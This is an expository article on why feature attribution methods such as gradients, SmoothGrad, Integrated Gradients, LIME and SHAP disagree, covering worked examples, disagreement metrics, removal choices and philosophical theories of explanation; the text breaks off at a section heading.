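# When feature attribution methods disagree: error or different questions

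## What it means for attribution methods to disagree

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, meant to show how much each feature contributed to a single prediction of a machine learning model. The features may be the fields of a loan application, the words of a news story or the pixels of an X-ray. Developers use attributions to debug models, auditors use them to check whether models rely on features they shouldn't, and people affected by a decision may use them to contest it.

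Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and two methods applied to the same prediction of the same model often contradict each other. For example, one may rank income as the most important feature while the other ranks it near the bottom. This is usually called the disagreement problem, after *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). On the distinct-questions view, disagreeing methods are mostly correct answers to different questions about the model, so users should choose the method that fits their question. On the error view, disagreement often shows that at least one method misdescribes the model, and talk of different questions excuses bad methods. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what the methods calculate.

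### What the common methods compute

The gradient method takes the derivative of the model's output f with respect to each feature, evaluated at the input x, so a feature scores high when a tiny change in it changes the output a lot. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They reasoned that the weights of a linear model give the importance of its pixels, and that a deep network is approximately linear close to any one image.

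Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that in a linear model this product, weight times value, is exactly what the feature adds to the total. They also note that if black pixels have the value 0, the map for a picture of a black ball can never highlight the ball. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and averages their gradients. They average because the derivatives of a deep network can swing widely between two images that look identical to a person, so a local average may mean more than the value at a single point.

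Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, covers a longer distance. It needs a baseline, a reference input x′ against which it compares the prediction, such as an all-black image. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

or, in words, the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, times the distance that the feature travels. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The name for this property is completeness.

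Other methods remove features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes them in a common notation. Occlusion replaces one feature, or a patch of an image, with a reference value and measures how far the output falls. LIME runs the model on many copies of the input with some features masked, then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features, which are added to an empty input one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's score is the average change in output when it is added. SHAP is the usual name for attribution methods that compute or estimate these values.

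Most models cannot run with an input missing, so removing a feature means replacing its value with something else, such as zero, a blur, or a draw from the data. The removal choice is the rule for picking that replacement. Marginal removal ignores the remaining features when filling in the value, while conditional removal uses values that are likely given those features, based on the data. For a person two meters tall, marginal removal of body weight may well put in 45 kilograms, but conditional removal almost never will.

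A method also has a neighborhood, the set of weighted, altered inputs over which it compares its simple description with the model. SmoothGrad's neighborhood consists of noisy copies of the input, and its width is the standard deviation of the noise, σ. LIME's consists of masked copies weighted by their similarity to the input, and the plain gradient's is only the immediate surroundings of the input.

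Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution describes what the model does, as opposed to how plausible it looks. A plausible attribution can easily be unfaithful. For example, a heatmap centered on the lung may convince a radiologist even though the model relied on the hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. Such a tag is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but should not affect the model's output. A faithfulness metric is meant to quantify faithfulness, usually by altering features and measuring how the output changes.

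### One function, several rankings

Take a model with two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = 4·min(x₁, 1) + x₂

at the input (2, 1), where f = 4 + 1 = 5. One can picture a credit score that awards up to four points for the first year in a job, nothing for later years, and one point per guarantor. The applicant has two years in the job and one guarantor.

The first term is flat beyond x₁ = 1, so the gradient at (2, 1) is (0, 1). By this measure the guarantor matters and the job does not. Setting each feature to zero in turn gives a different result. Without the job, the output falls by 4 to f(0, 1) = 1, and without the guarantor it falls by 1 to f(2, 0) = 4, so the job matters more. If the baseline is instead (1, 0), an applicant with one year in the job and no guarantor, replacing x₁ by 1 leaves the output at 5 and replacing x₂ by 0 lowers it to 4. The scores are then (0, 1) again, and all three calculations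 are correct.

| Method and setting | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 2 | 1.23 | 1 |
| Occlusion, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Occlusion, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The two SmoothGrad rows use the same method, model and input, and differ only in the width of the noise. The noise sometimes moves x₁ below 1, where the slope is 4, so the averaged score of x₁ is 4 times the probability of that happening. Wider noise raises this probability, and at a width of about 1.5 the ranking flips.

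The choice of removal method can have a similar effect when features are correlated. Suppose half of all applicants are at (0, 0) and half at (2, 1), so that the average output is 2.5 and the Shapley values sum to 2.5. Marginal removal assigns 2 points to the job and 0.5 to the guarantor. Conditional removal assigns 1.25 to each, because in these data either feature can be inferred from the other. A toy model in *GRANITE* (2026) shows the same behavior. One feature enters the formula as a linear term, which marginal removal recovers, while conditional removal adds a curved component that comes entirely from a correlated feature. Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional removal match in general only if the features are independent.

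Which row to read depends on what the user wants to learn or decide. An applicant who wonders whether another month in the job would raise the score should look at the gradient, which is 0 and correctly shows that it would not. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses job tenure at all would be wrong to read that 0 as "not used".

### Measuring disagreement

Different methods give scores in different units, such as a slope or a share of the output, so researchers mostly compare the scores' rankings and signs, not their sizes. Krishna and colleagues define six measures. To illustrate them with an invented example, suppose two methods score five features for their contribution to the denial of a loan. The features are ranked by the absolute value of their scores.

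| Feature | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | +0.50 | 1 | −6 | 1 |
| Income | −0.30 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| Debt | +0.20 | 3 | +2 | 4 |
| Age | −0.10 | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| Job tenure | −0.05 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Four of the measures use only the top k features. Suppose k = 3, and the top features are bankruptcy, income and debt for method A, and bankruptcy, age and income for method B. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two lists have in common, here 2/3. Rank agreement counts only common features in the same position, so it is 1/3 because only bankruptcy qualifies. Sign agreement counts only common features with the same sign, so it is also 1/3 because only income qualifies. Signed rank agreement counts only common features that match in both position and sign, so it is 0 because neither feature qualifies.

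The remaining two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, here all five. Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Its formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Here the squared differences sum to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both lists, which here is 8 out of 10.

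So the same two lists can have an agreement of 0, 0.8, or something in between, depending on the measure. A disagreement figure means little without the name of the measure and the value of k. Feature agreement can also have a minimum above 0. Krishna and colleagues use k = 5 for a dataset on criminal reoffending with seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three features, and feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. In the credit example, the gradient and removal to zero have a rank correlation of −1 and no overlap at k = 1, but their feature agreement at k = 2 is a perfect 1.

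All six measures compare one list with another, not with the model, so two lists can agree completely even if both are wrong about what the model does.

### Four sources of conflicting scores

In the credit example, the methods disagree because they measure different quantities, a slope and a drop relative to some baseline. Methods can still disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values split the change evenly, since neither feature raises the output without the other. Although Integrated Gradients is their own method, Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". A single method can also give different results under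 different settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, reports an earlier finding that the focus of an occlusion heatmap shifts with the size of the gray square that covers the image.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, think that differences of this kind account for most of the problem. They sort methods for neural networks by what they measure: sensitivity to small changes, contribution relative to a fixed reference such as zero, contribution relative to a reference that the user picks, and contribution relative to the average prediction. In one of their simulations, a feature with an average value of 2 adds its value to the outcome. Its score averages about 2 when the baseline is zero and about 0 when the baseline is the mean, and both scores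 are accurate. Their simulations use simple synthetic data without correlated features or interactions, so they don't show how much of the disagreement on real data arises this way.

Estimation error is the gap between the quantity a method is defined to compute and the number its implementation returns. Software for Integrated Gradients replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. In the credit example with a zero baseline, five evenly spaced points ending at the input give x₁ a score of 3.2, while the exact value is 4. Using a single point at the input is equivalent to Gradient × Input, which gives x₁ a score of 0 and reverses the ranking. The error is detectable here because the scores add up to 1, while completeness requires them to add up to 5. Exact Shapley values need the model's output for every subset of features, which means over a million subsets for 20 features,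 so practical versions sample subsets, and two runs can give different scores. More computation reduces disagreements caused by estimation error, but not the other kinds.

A method may also fail to reflect the model. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient method but discards negative values as it passes derivatives backward, so the result is no longer the derivative of anything in particular. Sarpong and Commey list it among the methods that fail a basic check, which is that replacing the model's weights with random ones should substantially change the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a milder complaint about DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which send scores backward through the network by special rules. These methods can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input, so the attributions partly depend on how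 the network is built.

Finally, the scores may describe a different model. Let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂. At (2, 1) it also outputs 5, but setting features to zero gives scores of (2, 3), where f gave (4, 1). Each attribution is correct for its own function. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that, across 20 datasets, 76.8% of pairs of models that make the same predictions differ on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% share none of the three. In a case study on census data, boosted decision trees and logistic regression gave 200 people identical predictions, but at least one top-three feature differed for 99.5% of them. An auditor who receives attributions for a retrained or simplified copy of the deployed system should expect such conflicts, and no choice of attribution method will remove them.

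Sarpong and Commey propose first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing their removal choices and baselines, and then measuring each method's estimation error against a run that uses more compute. They would report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches. The procedure is sensible, though a method that ignores the model needs a separate test.

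They also go too far in concluding that disagreement under different settings reflects the settings and not the model. For any linear model, Gradient × Input and removal to zero give identical scores. When the scores differ, as 0 and 4 do for x₁, the model must be nonlinear somewhere between zero and the input, which neither score reveals alone.

### The two views in their strongest forms

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (XAI stands for explainable AI), give one of the firmest statements of the distinct-questions view. They consider it a misconception that explanation methods can be wrong. They argue that a model can be arbitrarily complex while an explanation has to be simple, so every explanation leaves something out, and a method is not wrong for describing only one formal aspect of the model. Local function approximation makes this precise by treating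 many methods as fits of a simple function over different neighborhoods. On this view, asking which of the rows for the credit score is correct is like asking whether the mean or the median is the correct summary of a set of incomes.

Freiesleben and König deny that one technique could suit every purpose, but they don't endorse using any method for anything. They think a technique without a purpose should be discarded, and they criticize methods that probe a model on inputs unlike any in its training data.

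Those who see disagreement as error can start from the same flat function. Sundararajan and colleagues use 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For x of 0 or more, this is min(x, 1), the shape of the job term in the credit score. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so it gives x no credit. They think every attribution method should give a feature a nonzero score when the input and baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ, and the gradient fails this condition. Krishna and colleagues suggest that, as models grow more complex, methods may generate "differently false explanations".

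The view that attribution methods answer different questions has trouble with one objection. Every procedure gives the correct answer to some question, even one that multiplies each feature by a random number, so meeting that standard cannot separate good methods from bad. Users also asked what the model relied on, rather than for the value of a path integral. *Position* (2026) argues that explainable AI is causal inquiry in disguise and that explanations have a target to match, though that target is reality, which is a different standard from faithfulness to a model.

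Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, raise a problem for both sides. They treat an attribution as a statistic, a short summary of a complicated function, and hold that a statistic has an interpretation only if it clearly formalizes some intuitive concept. Several early definitions of what a machine can compute turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they captured the same idea. Attribution methods are all meant to formalize "which features are important for the prediction", but they diverge, so they cannot all have captured it. Someone who thinks the methods answer different questions can reply that importance was never a single concept, but must then name the question each method answers, in terms a user would recognize. This is easy for the gradient and for removal to zero, but it is hard to see what the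 question would be for guided backpropagation.

The two sides also interpret manipulation differently. Researchers have trained models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use, so the attributions hide the discrimination. Error theorists say these attributions misdescribe the model. Freiesleben and König reply that the scores still correctly describe what they measure, and that such cases show how hard the scores are to interpret. They add that nobody can fool every technique at once, but this is little help to an auditor who has only one.

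Frequent disagreement alone supports neither view, since both predict it. The distinct-questions view would gain support if methods disagreed less once researchers matched the target, the baseline and the neighborhood, and if each method then did best on the question it is defined to answer. Koenen and Wright give a small example. In their simulations, plain gradients failed to track how much each feature contributed to individual predictions, but for linear effects they almost perfectly separated the features that had any effect from those that had none.

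If methods still disagree after such matching, with estimation error under control, that would support the error view. So would scores that stay the same when someone randomizes the model's weights. The most direct evidence would come from building a model to rely on a known spurious feature, then finding that a method gives that feature little or no attribution even though its makers recommend it for detecting such features. The recommendation is essential because, in the credit example, a score of 0 for x₁ counts against the gradient only if someone has proposed the gradient as a way to tell whether the model uses x₁.

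## Mathematical evidence that methods compute different things

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) provides the clearest formal support for the view that attribution methods answer different questions. It shows that eight common methods each fit a simple function to the model over some neighborhood of the input. Two methods can therefore disagree because they use different neighborhoods, even if neither makes a mistake. Han and Lakkaraju, who also worked on the paper that named the disagreement problem, offer this result as the explanation for it.

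### Eight methods as local fits

Their framework is called local function approximation. Let f be the model, x₀ the input, and G a class of simple functions, usually the linear ones. A random variable ξ with distribution Z turns x₀ into altered inputs, by adding noise to it, scaling it or masking parts of it. A loss ℓ measures how badly a simple function g matches f at an altered input. The explanation is then

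g* = argmin over g in G of E_{ξ∼Z} [ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

or, in words, the simple function with the smallest average loss over the neighborhood. If g is linear, its weights are the attribution.

The methods differ in the neighborhood and in what the fit tries to match.

| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | x₀ + ξ, with Gaussian ξ of width σ | Slopes of f |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | ξ times x₀, with ξ uniform between 0 and 1 | Slopes of f |
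| LIME | x₀ with some features set to zero, weighted by similarity to x₀ | Outputs of f |
| KernelSHAP | The same masked inputs, with different weights | Outputs of f |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression and differs from LIME only in its weights. With four features, it gives a mask that keeps one or three of them twice the weight of a mask that keeps two. The plain gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad as σ approaches zero, and Gradient × Input is the limit of Integrated Gradients as ξ approaches 1. Occlusion and C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of masking features, also fit the scheme. C-LIME matches outputs and SmoothGrad matches slopes, but with enough samples they return the same scores, so the choice of neighborhood affects the result here and the choice of loss does not.

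To check the theory, Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from World Health Organization data and compared seven of the methods on 100 predictions. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar scores, while LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input formed a second cluster. Random faults in the methods would be unlikely to produce this grouping. However, the comparison measured distances between raw scores, and scores in the second cluster include a factor of x, so some of the distance between the clusters comes from a difference in units.

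The framework also fits the five methods in the second cluster only loosely. By definition, f and g should take the same kind of input, so that g is a simplified copy of the model. These five methods instead compare f at the altered input with g at ξ, which is a mask or a scaling factor. Han and colleagues concede that on continuous data LIME's version of this "is not true function approximation". The framework still describes what these methods calculate, but a user can't run the resulting g on a new applicant.

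### The no free lunch theorem

Since each explanation fits one neighborhood, it may fit badly elsewhere. Han and colleagues turn this into what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any function in G can achieve over all inputs:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of ℓ

The theorem shows that no matter how well an explanation g* fits its own neighborhood, there is another neighborhood in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G).

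The proof constructs that neighborhood from the input where g* matches f worst. The loss at that input is at least d(f, G), because no function in G has a worst-case loss below d(f, G). The new neighborhood is the straight line from x₀ to that input, including the input itself, so the largest loss on it is also at least d(f, G).

For example, the gradient of the credit score 4·min(x₁, 1) + x₂ around an applicant with two years in the job and one guarantor corresponds to the linear function 4 + x₂. This function is exactly right for anyone with at least a year in the job, but 4 points too high for someone who has just started. Over a neighborhood that covers zero to two years in the job, the linear function with the smallest maximum error is 1 + 2x₁ + x₂, which is never off by more than 1 point.

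The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees only one bad point and a neighborhood drawn to include it. The average loss in that neighborhood could still be small, and perhaps nobody cares about applicants like the one at that point. For a linear model, d(f, G) is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a bad point.

The theorem also doesn't imply that all methods are equally good, unlike the best-known no free lunch theorems in learning theory, under which all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A list of random scores satisfies the theorem but is a poor fit even right next to x₀. So the theorem rules out one attribution that is right for every neighborhood, but one method could still be worse than another in every neighborhood anyone cares about.

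### Which method to choose

Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method by a rule they call model recovery. If the model is itself a function in G, the method should return that function for at least one setting of its neighborhood. They consider this a sanity check, since a method that can't describe a linear model with a linear explanation seems unlikely to do better on a neural network.

For a linear model f(x) = w·x with continuous features, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and C-LIME return the weights w. Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion return each weight multiplied by its feature's value. For example, if f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is (6, 1), the output is 9. SmoothGrad returns (1, 3) and Integrated Gradients returns (6, 3), so they rank the two features in opposite orders. In an experiment with a linear regression on the life expectancy data,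 the methods split into the same two groups.

Integrated Gradients fails the recovery rule on continuous data, but its result of (6, 3) correctly shows how many of the 9 points came from each feature. The rule favors methods that give (1, 3), which is how many points one more unit of each feature would add. Han and colleagues don't show that users want to know the effect of one more unit rather than where the points came from.

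The proposed repair is to compare f and g at the same altered input. Integrated Gradients then no longer multiplies by x and becomes the average slope along the path. In the credit example with a zero baseline, the original scores are (4, 1), which add up to the output of 5, while the repaired scores are (2, 1), which add up to only 3. The repaired method therefore loses completeness, which is one of the main reasons to use Integrated Gradients.

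Methods that only switch features on and off have a further problem with continuous data. The function sin(πx) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, but reaches 1 in between. At x = 1, setting the feature to zero doesn't change the output, so Occlusion gives it a score of 0. Han and colleagues use waves like this to argue against using LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion for continuous features. The same problem affects Integrated Gradients, which they don't advise against. It also gives a score of 0 here, repaired or not, because the upward and downward slopes along the path cancel out.

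Their final advice depends on the type of input. For continuous features, they recommend SmoothGrad, the plain gradient, C-LIME, or the repaired versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. For binary features, such as whether a word is present, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. They think none of the eight methods suits discrete features with more than two values, and suggest using the framework to design a new method. For each type, the user has to choose a neighborhood that suits the context.

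That last choice often matters most. SmoothGrad passes the recovery rule at any width, but in the credit example its ranking depends on the width. The framework doesn't determine which width an auditor should use, but it is more helpful once the auditor has decided which inputs are relevant. If the auditor cares equally about all applicants with zero to two years in the job, the neighborhood is uniform over that range, and the best linear fit gives 2 points per year, whether it is fitted to slopes or outputs.

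### Methods outside the framework

Several popular methods don't fit a simple function to the model over any neighborhood. Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation and the similar DeconvNet because earlier work found that their attributions are independent of the model. They put Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad in the same group. Grad-CAM, which is widely used for images, builds a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer. Han and colleagues also exclude DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation because their scores depend partly on how the network is built. Methods that report only the size of a gradient don't fit such a function either, because they can never return a negative weight.

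A method excluded from the result about the eight methods may still depend on the model. Sarpong and Commey list FullGrad, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that respond to randomizing the model's weights, and they report that Grad-CAM partially passes this test. But anyone who defends a Grad-CAM heatmap as the correct answer to a different question has to identify that question without relying on the eight-method result.

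### What it means to remove a feature

For methods that remove features, the neighborhood depends on what replaces the missing values. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods in terms of three choices: how the method removes features, which behavior of the model it explains, and how it summarizes each feature's influence. The paper recombines these choices to produce more than 60 new methods.

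Some of the clearest examples of methods answering different questions come from methods that explain different model behaviors. Most explain the prediction, but some explain the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a loan, mostly because of the applicant's income. Income then also made the prediction less accurate. A method that explains the refusal and one that explains the accuracy will give income opposite signs, and few people would see a contradiction.

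The choice of how to remove features is more contentious. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second feature. Suppose both features follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0, and have a correlation of 0.8. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Computing Shapley values requires the expected output for each set of known features.

| Known features | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
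|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. In that case, marginal removal gives the overall average of x₁ (0), while conditional removal gives the average of x₁ among people with x₂ = 1 (0.8).

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Under marginal removal, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so their scores are 1 and 0. Under conditional removal, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its score is 0.6. x₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.4, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

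Marginal removal measures how the model's output changes when someone sets a feature's value and leaves the others alone, while conditional removal measures how much an observer learns about the output from the feature's value. Both results are correct, but the 0.4 does not mean that the model uses x₂.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call marginal Shapley values true to the model and conditional ones true to the data. They think the choice should depend on the application. They trained a linear model to predict mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. Marginal Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, while conditional ones gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. Conditional values could therefore help an auditor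 who suspects that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers left out, though the researchers note that a simple correlation analysis can also find these.

Others have argued that one removal choice is right in general. Covert and colleagues hold that only conditional removal is consistent with the axioms of probability. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, hold that marginal removal is the right way to drop a feature, and that people who tried to improve SHAP by making it conditional made it worse. Covert and colleagues treat a missing feature as a value that an observer doesn't know, while Janzing and colleagues treat it as a value that someone could set from outside. Each argument is sound for its own idea of absence, which supports the distinct-questions view more than it supports either side's conclusion.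 *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

When the correlation is perfect, so that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models f = x₁ and h = x₂ give the same output for every person in the data. Marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for h, while conditional ones are (0.5, 0.5) for both. Marginal removal reveals which feature the formula contains, but only by running the model on people who don't exist, whose x₁ and x₂ differ. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove more generally that two models that agree on all realistic inputs always get the same conditional attributions, but can get different ones under marginal removal or removal to a baseline. They add that conditional removal takes more complex and error-prone estimation, so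 in practice the methods' results may differ because of estimation error as well as because they measure different things.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a removal method that depends on which features cause which. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, if x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 raises x₁ to 0.8 on average, and the scores are (0.6, 0.4), as under conditional removal. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the scores are (1, 0). The model and the correlation are the same in all three cases. Predicting whether raising x₂ in real life would change the model's output therefore requires causal knowledge that may not be in the model or the data.

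### Is it meaningful to ask which method is correct?

Sarpong and Commey conclude from results like these that asking which of two disagreeing methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers. An axiom here is a formal requirement on the scores, such as completeness. Their July 2026 taxonomy sorts methods by five choices: the meaning of a missing feature, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of altered inputs and, for methods that send scores backward through a network, the quantity the scores must preserve. In their example of disagreement without error, as in the credit score example, the scores change when only the baseline changes.

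But Sarpong and Commey favor some choices over others in their practical advice. They say a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images, and they recommend marginal Shapley values as the default for tree-based models on tabular data. Such advice makes sense only if some choices serve users' purposes better than others. Which method is correct may be an ill-posed question in the abstract, but it often has an answer once someone specifies what the attribution is for.

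Under their four-step check, a disagreement counts as substantive only if the methods share an output, features, removal choice and baseline, and estimation error doesn't explain the gap. The disagreement between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4) in the example above fails this check because the removal choices differ. The common comparison between plain gradients and KernelSHAP also fails. Sarpong and Commey say these two methods compute such different quantities that agreement would be strange.

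The check misclassifies some cases. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values disagree about min(x₁, x₂) even with the same baseline. Both calculations can be done by hand, so there is no estimation error. The disagreement counts as substantive under the four steps, but neither method is wrong, because they only differ in how they divide a joint effect.

Elsewhere, Sarpong and Commey state a stricter principle, under which the methods must also share a path and a distribution of altered inputs. The disagreement about the minimum would then not count as substantive. But two methods that match in all these respects and have no estimation error will usually be the same method under two names. Substantive disagreement between correctly programmed methods is then almost impossible by definition, so not finding any would not support the distinct-questions view. The check and their ten-item checklist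 of choices a study should report are still useful for catching careless comparisons.

### From a definite quantity to somebody's question

The mathematics shows that many methods compute well-defined but different quantities. This alone doesn't establish the distinct-questions view, because a quantity can be well defined without being something anyone wants to know.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of Shapley values are useful for particular purposes. In one experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. They concluded that marginal values are more helpful to applicants who want to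 know what to change.

But the result follows almost entirely from the definition. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the log odds of default by exactly this amount, so no other ranking could do better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the connection. The experiment confirms that marginal values answer the question of what happens when someone replaces a feature by its average, but an actual applicant may be unable to make such a change, or may have to change several features together.

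Their other experiment concerns a question about the world, namely which genes affect a drug response. They used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Then they trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features out of each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because they also gave credit to genes that the lasso left out but that were correlated with genes it used. This is useful to a biologist who wants genes to test and doesn't care about the lasso itself. But the biologist could also use a better model. When Chen and colleagues trained an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, marginal values worked about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

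In both experiments, a researcher first chose a purpose and then found a quantity to match it. With image attributions, the purpose of the quantity is often unclear. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that, for most methods, a region's brightness influenced its score more than how informative the region was for the task. Watermarks received more importance when they were bright, and most methods gave them less importance when the researchers inverted the colors so that the watermarks had low pixel values. This behavior is expected from methods that multiply by the pixel value, and their scores may be exactly what the formulas prescribe. But users rarely consult a heatmap to learn which pixels are bright. The heatmaps did contain some information about the task, but a user would have trouble separating it from the effect of brightness.

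The choice of baseline can cause the same kind of mismatch. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* argues that different baselines can support different scientific questions, and points out that regions resembling a constant baseline can get low scores even when they are important. For example, open water usually looks dark on radar, so with a black baseline, the pixels that show a flood could get low scores. Those scores would correctly measure how much the output changes when the pixels turn black, which is very little because they are nearly black already. An analyst who wants to know whether the model recognizes water needs a different baseline.

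If a model ignores a feature, its marginal Shapley value is always 0, so a value that is clearly nonzero after allowing for estimation error shows that the model uses the feature. But a value of 0 doesn't show that the model ignores it. By the formula above, an applicant with an average income gets a score of 0 for income, no matter how heavily the model relies on it. That score is correct, because income didn't move this applicant's prediction away from the average. To find out whether the model uses income at all, an auditor has to look at applicants with other incomes.

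## What theories of explanation say about competing attributions

An attribution method's formula determines what it calculates, but whether the result explains a prediction depends on what an explanation is. Philosophers of science have debated this for decades. Some of their theories allow two different explanations of the same event to be correct, which fits the view that disagreeing methods answer different questions. The main objection to such permissive theories came from the same debate.

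### Questions with a built-in contrast

Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. According to *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson 1993), he divides such a question into three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class is a set of alternatives, of which only the topic is true. The relevance relation determines what kind of fact counts as an answer.

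People often leave the contrast unstated. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean "Why did Adam, rather than Satan, eat it?", among other things. *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, which uses this example, notes that "because he was hungry" is a good answer to some of these questions and a bad answer to others. The relevance relation can vary too. Normally, the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow, not the reverse. But van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, tells a story in which someone chose a tower's height so that its shadow would reach a certain terrace. In that case, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

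Peter Lipton argued in a 1990 paper on contrastive explanation that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a hiring decision. A college degree may help explain why a company hired someone rather than nobody, but not why it hired that person rather than another candidate with the same degree.

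All three parts of a why-question have counterparts in feature attribution. The topic is the prediction, the contrast is the output at the baseline or a rival class, and the relevance relation corresponds to the removal choice and the neighborhood. In the credit example, with a baseline of (0, 0), the question is why the score is 5 rather than 0, and with a baseline of (1, 0), it is why the score is 5 rather than 4. The attributions, (4, 1) and (0, 1), no longer conflict once the contrast is explicit.

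On van Fraassen's account, a why-question arises only if the topic is true and the alternatives are false. Some attributions fail this condition. With a baseline of (1, 1), the credit score is also 5, so there is no difference to explain. Occlusion will still return scores of (0, 0), but concluding that neither feature matters would be a mistake. The right response is to reject the question and pick another baseline.

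Stating the contrast doesn't resolve every conflict, though. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide min(x₁, x₂) differently even when both explain the same output against the same baseline. In van Fraassen's terms, the two methods share a topic and a contrast class and differ only in the relevance relation.

### Attribution methods with an explicit foil

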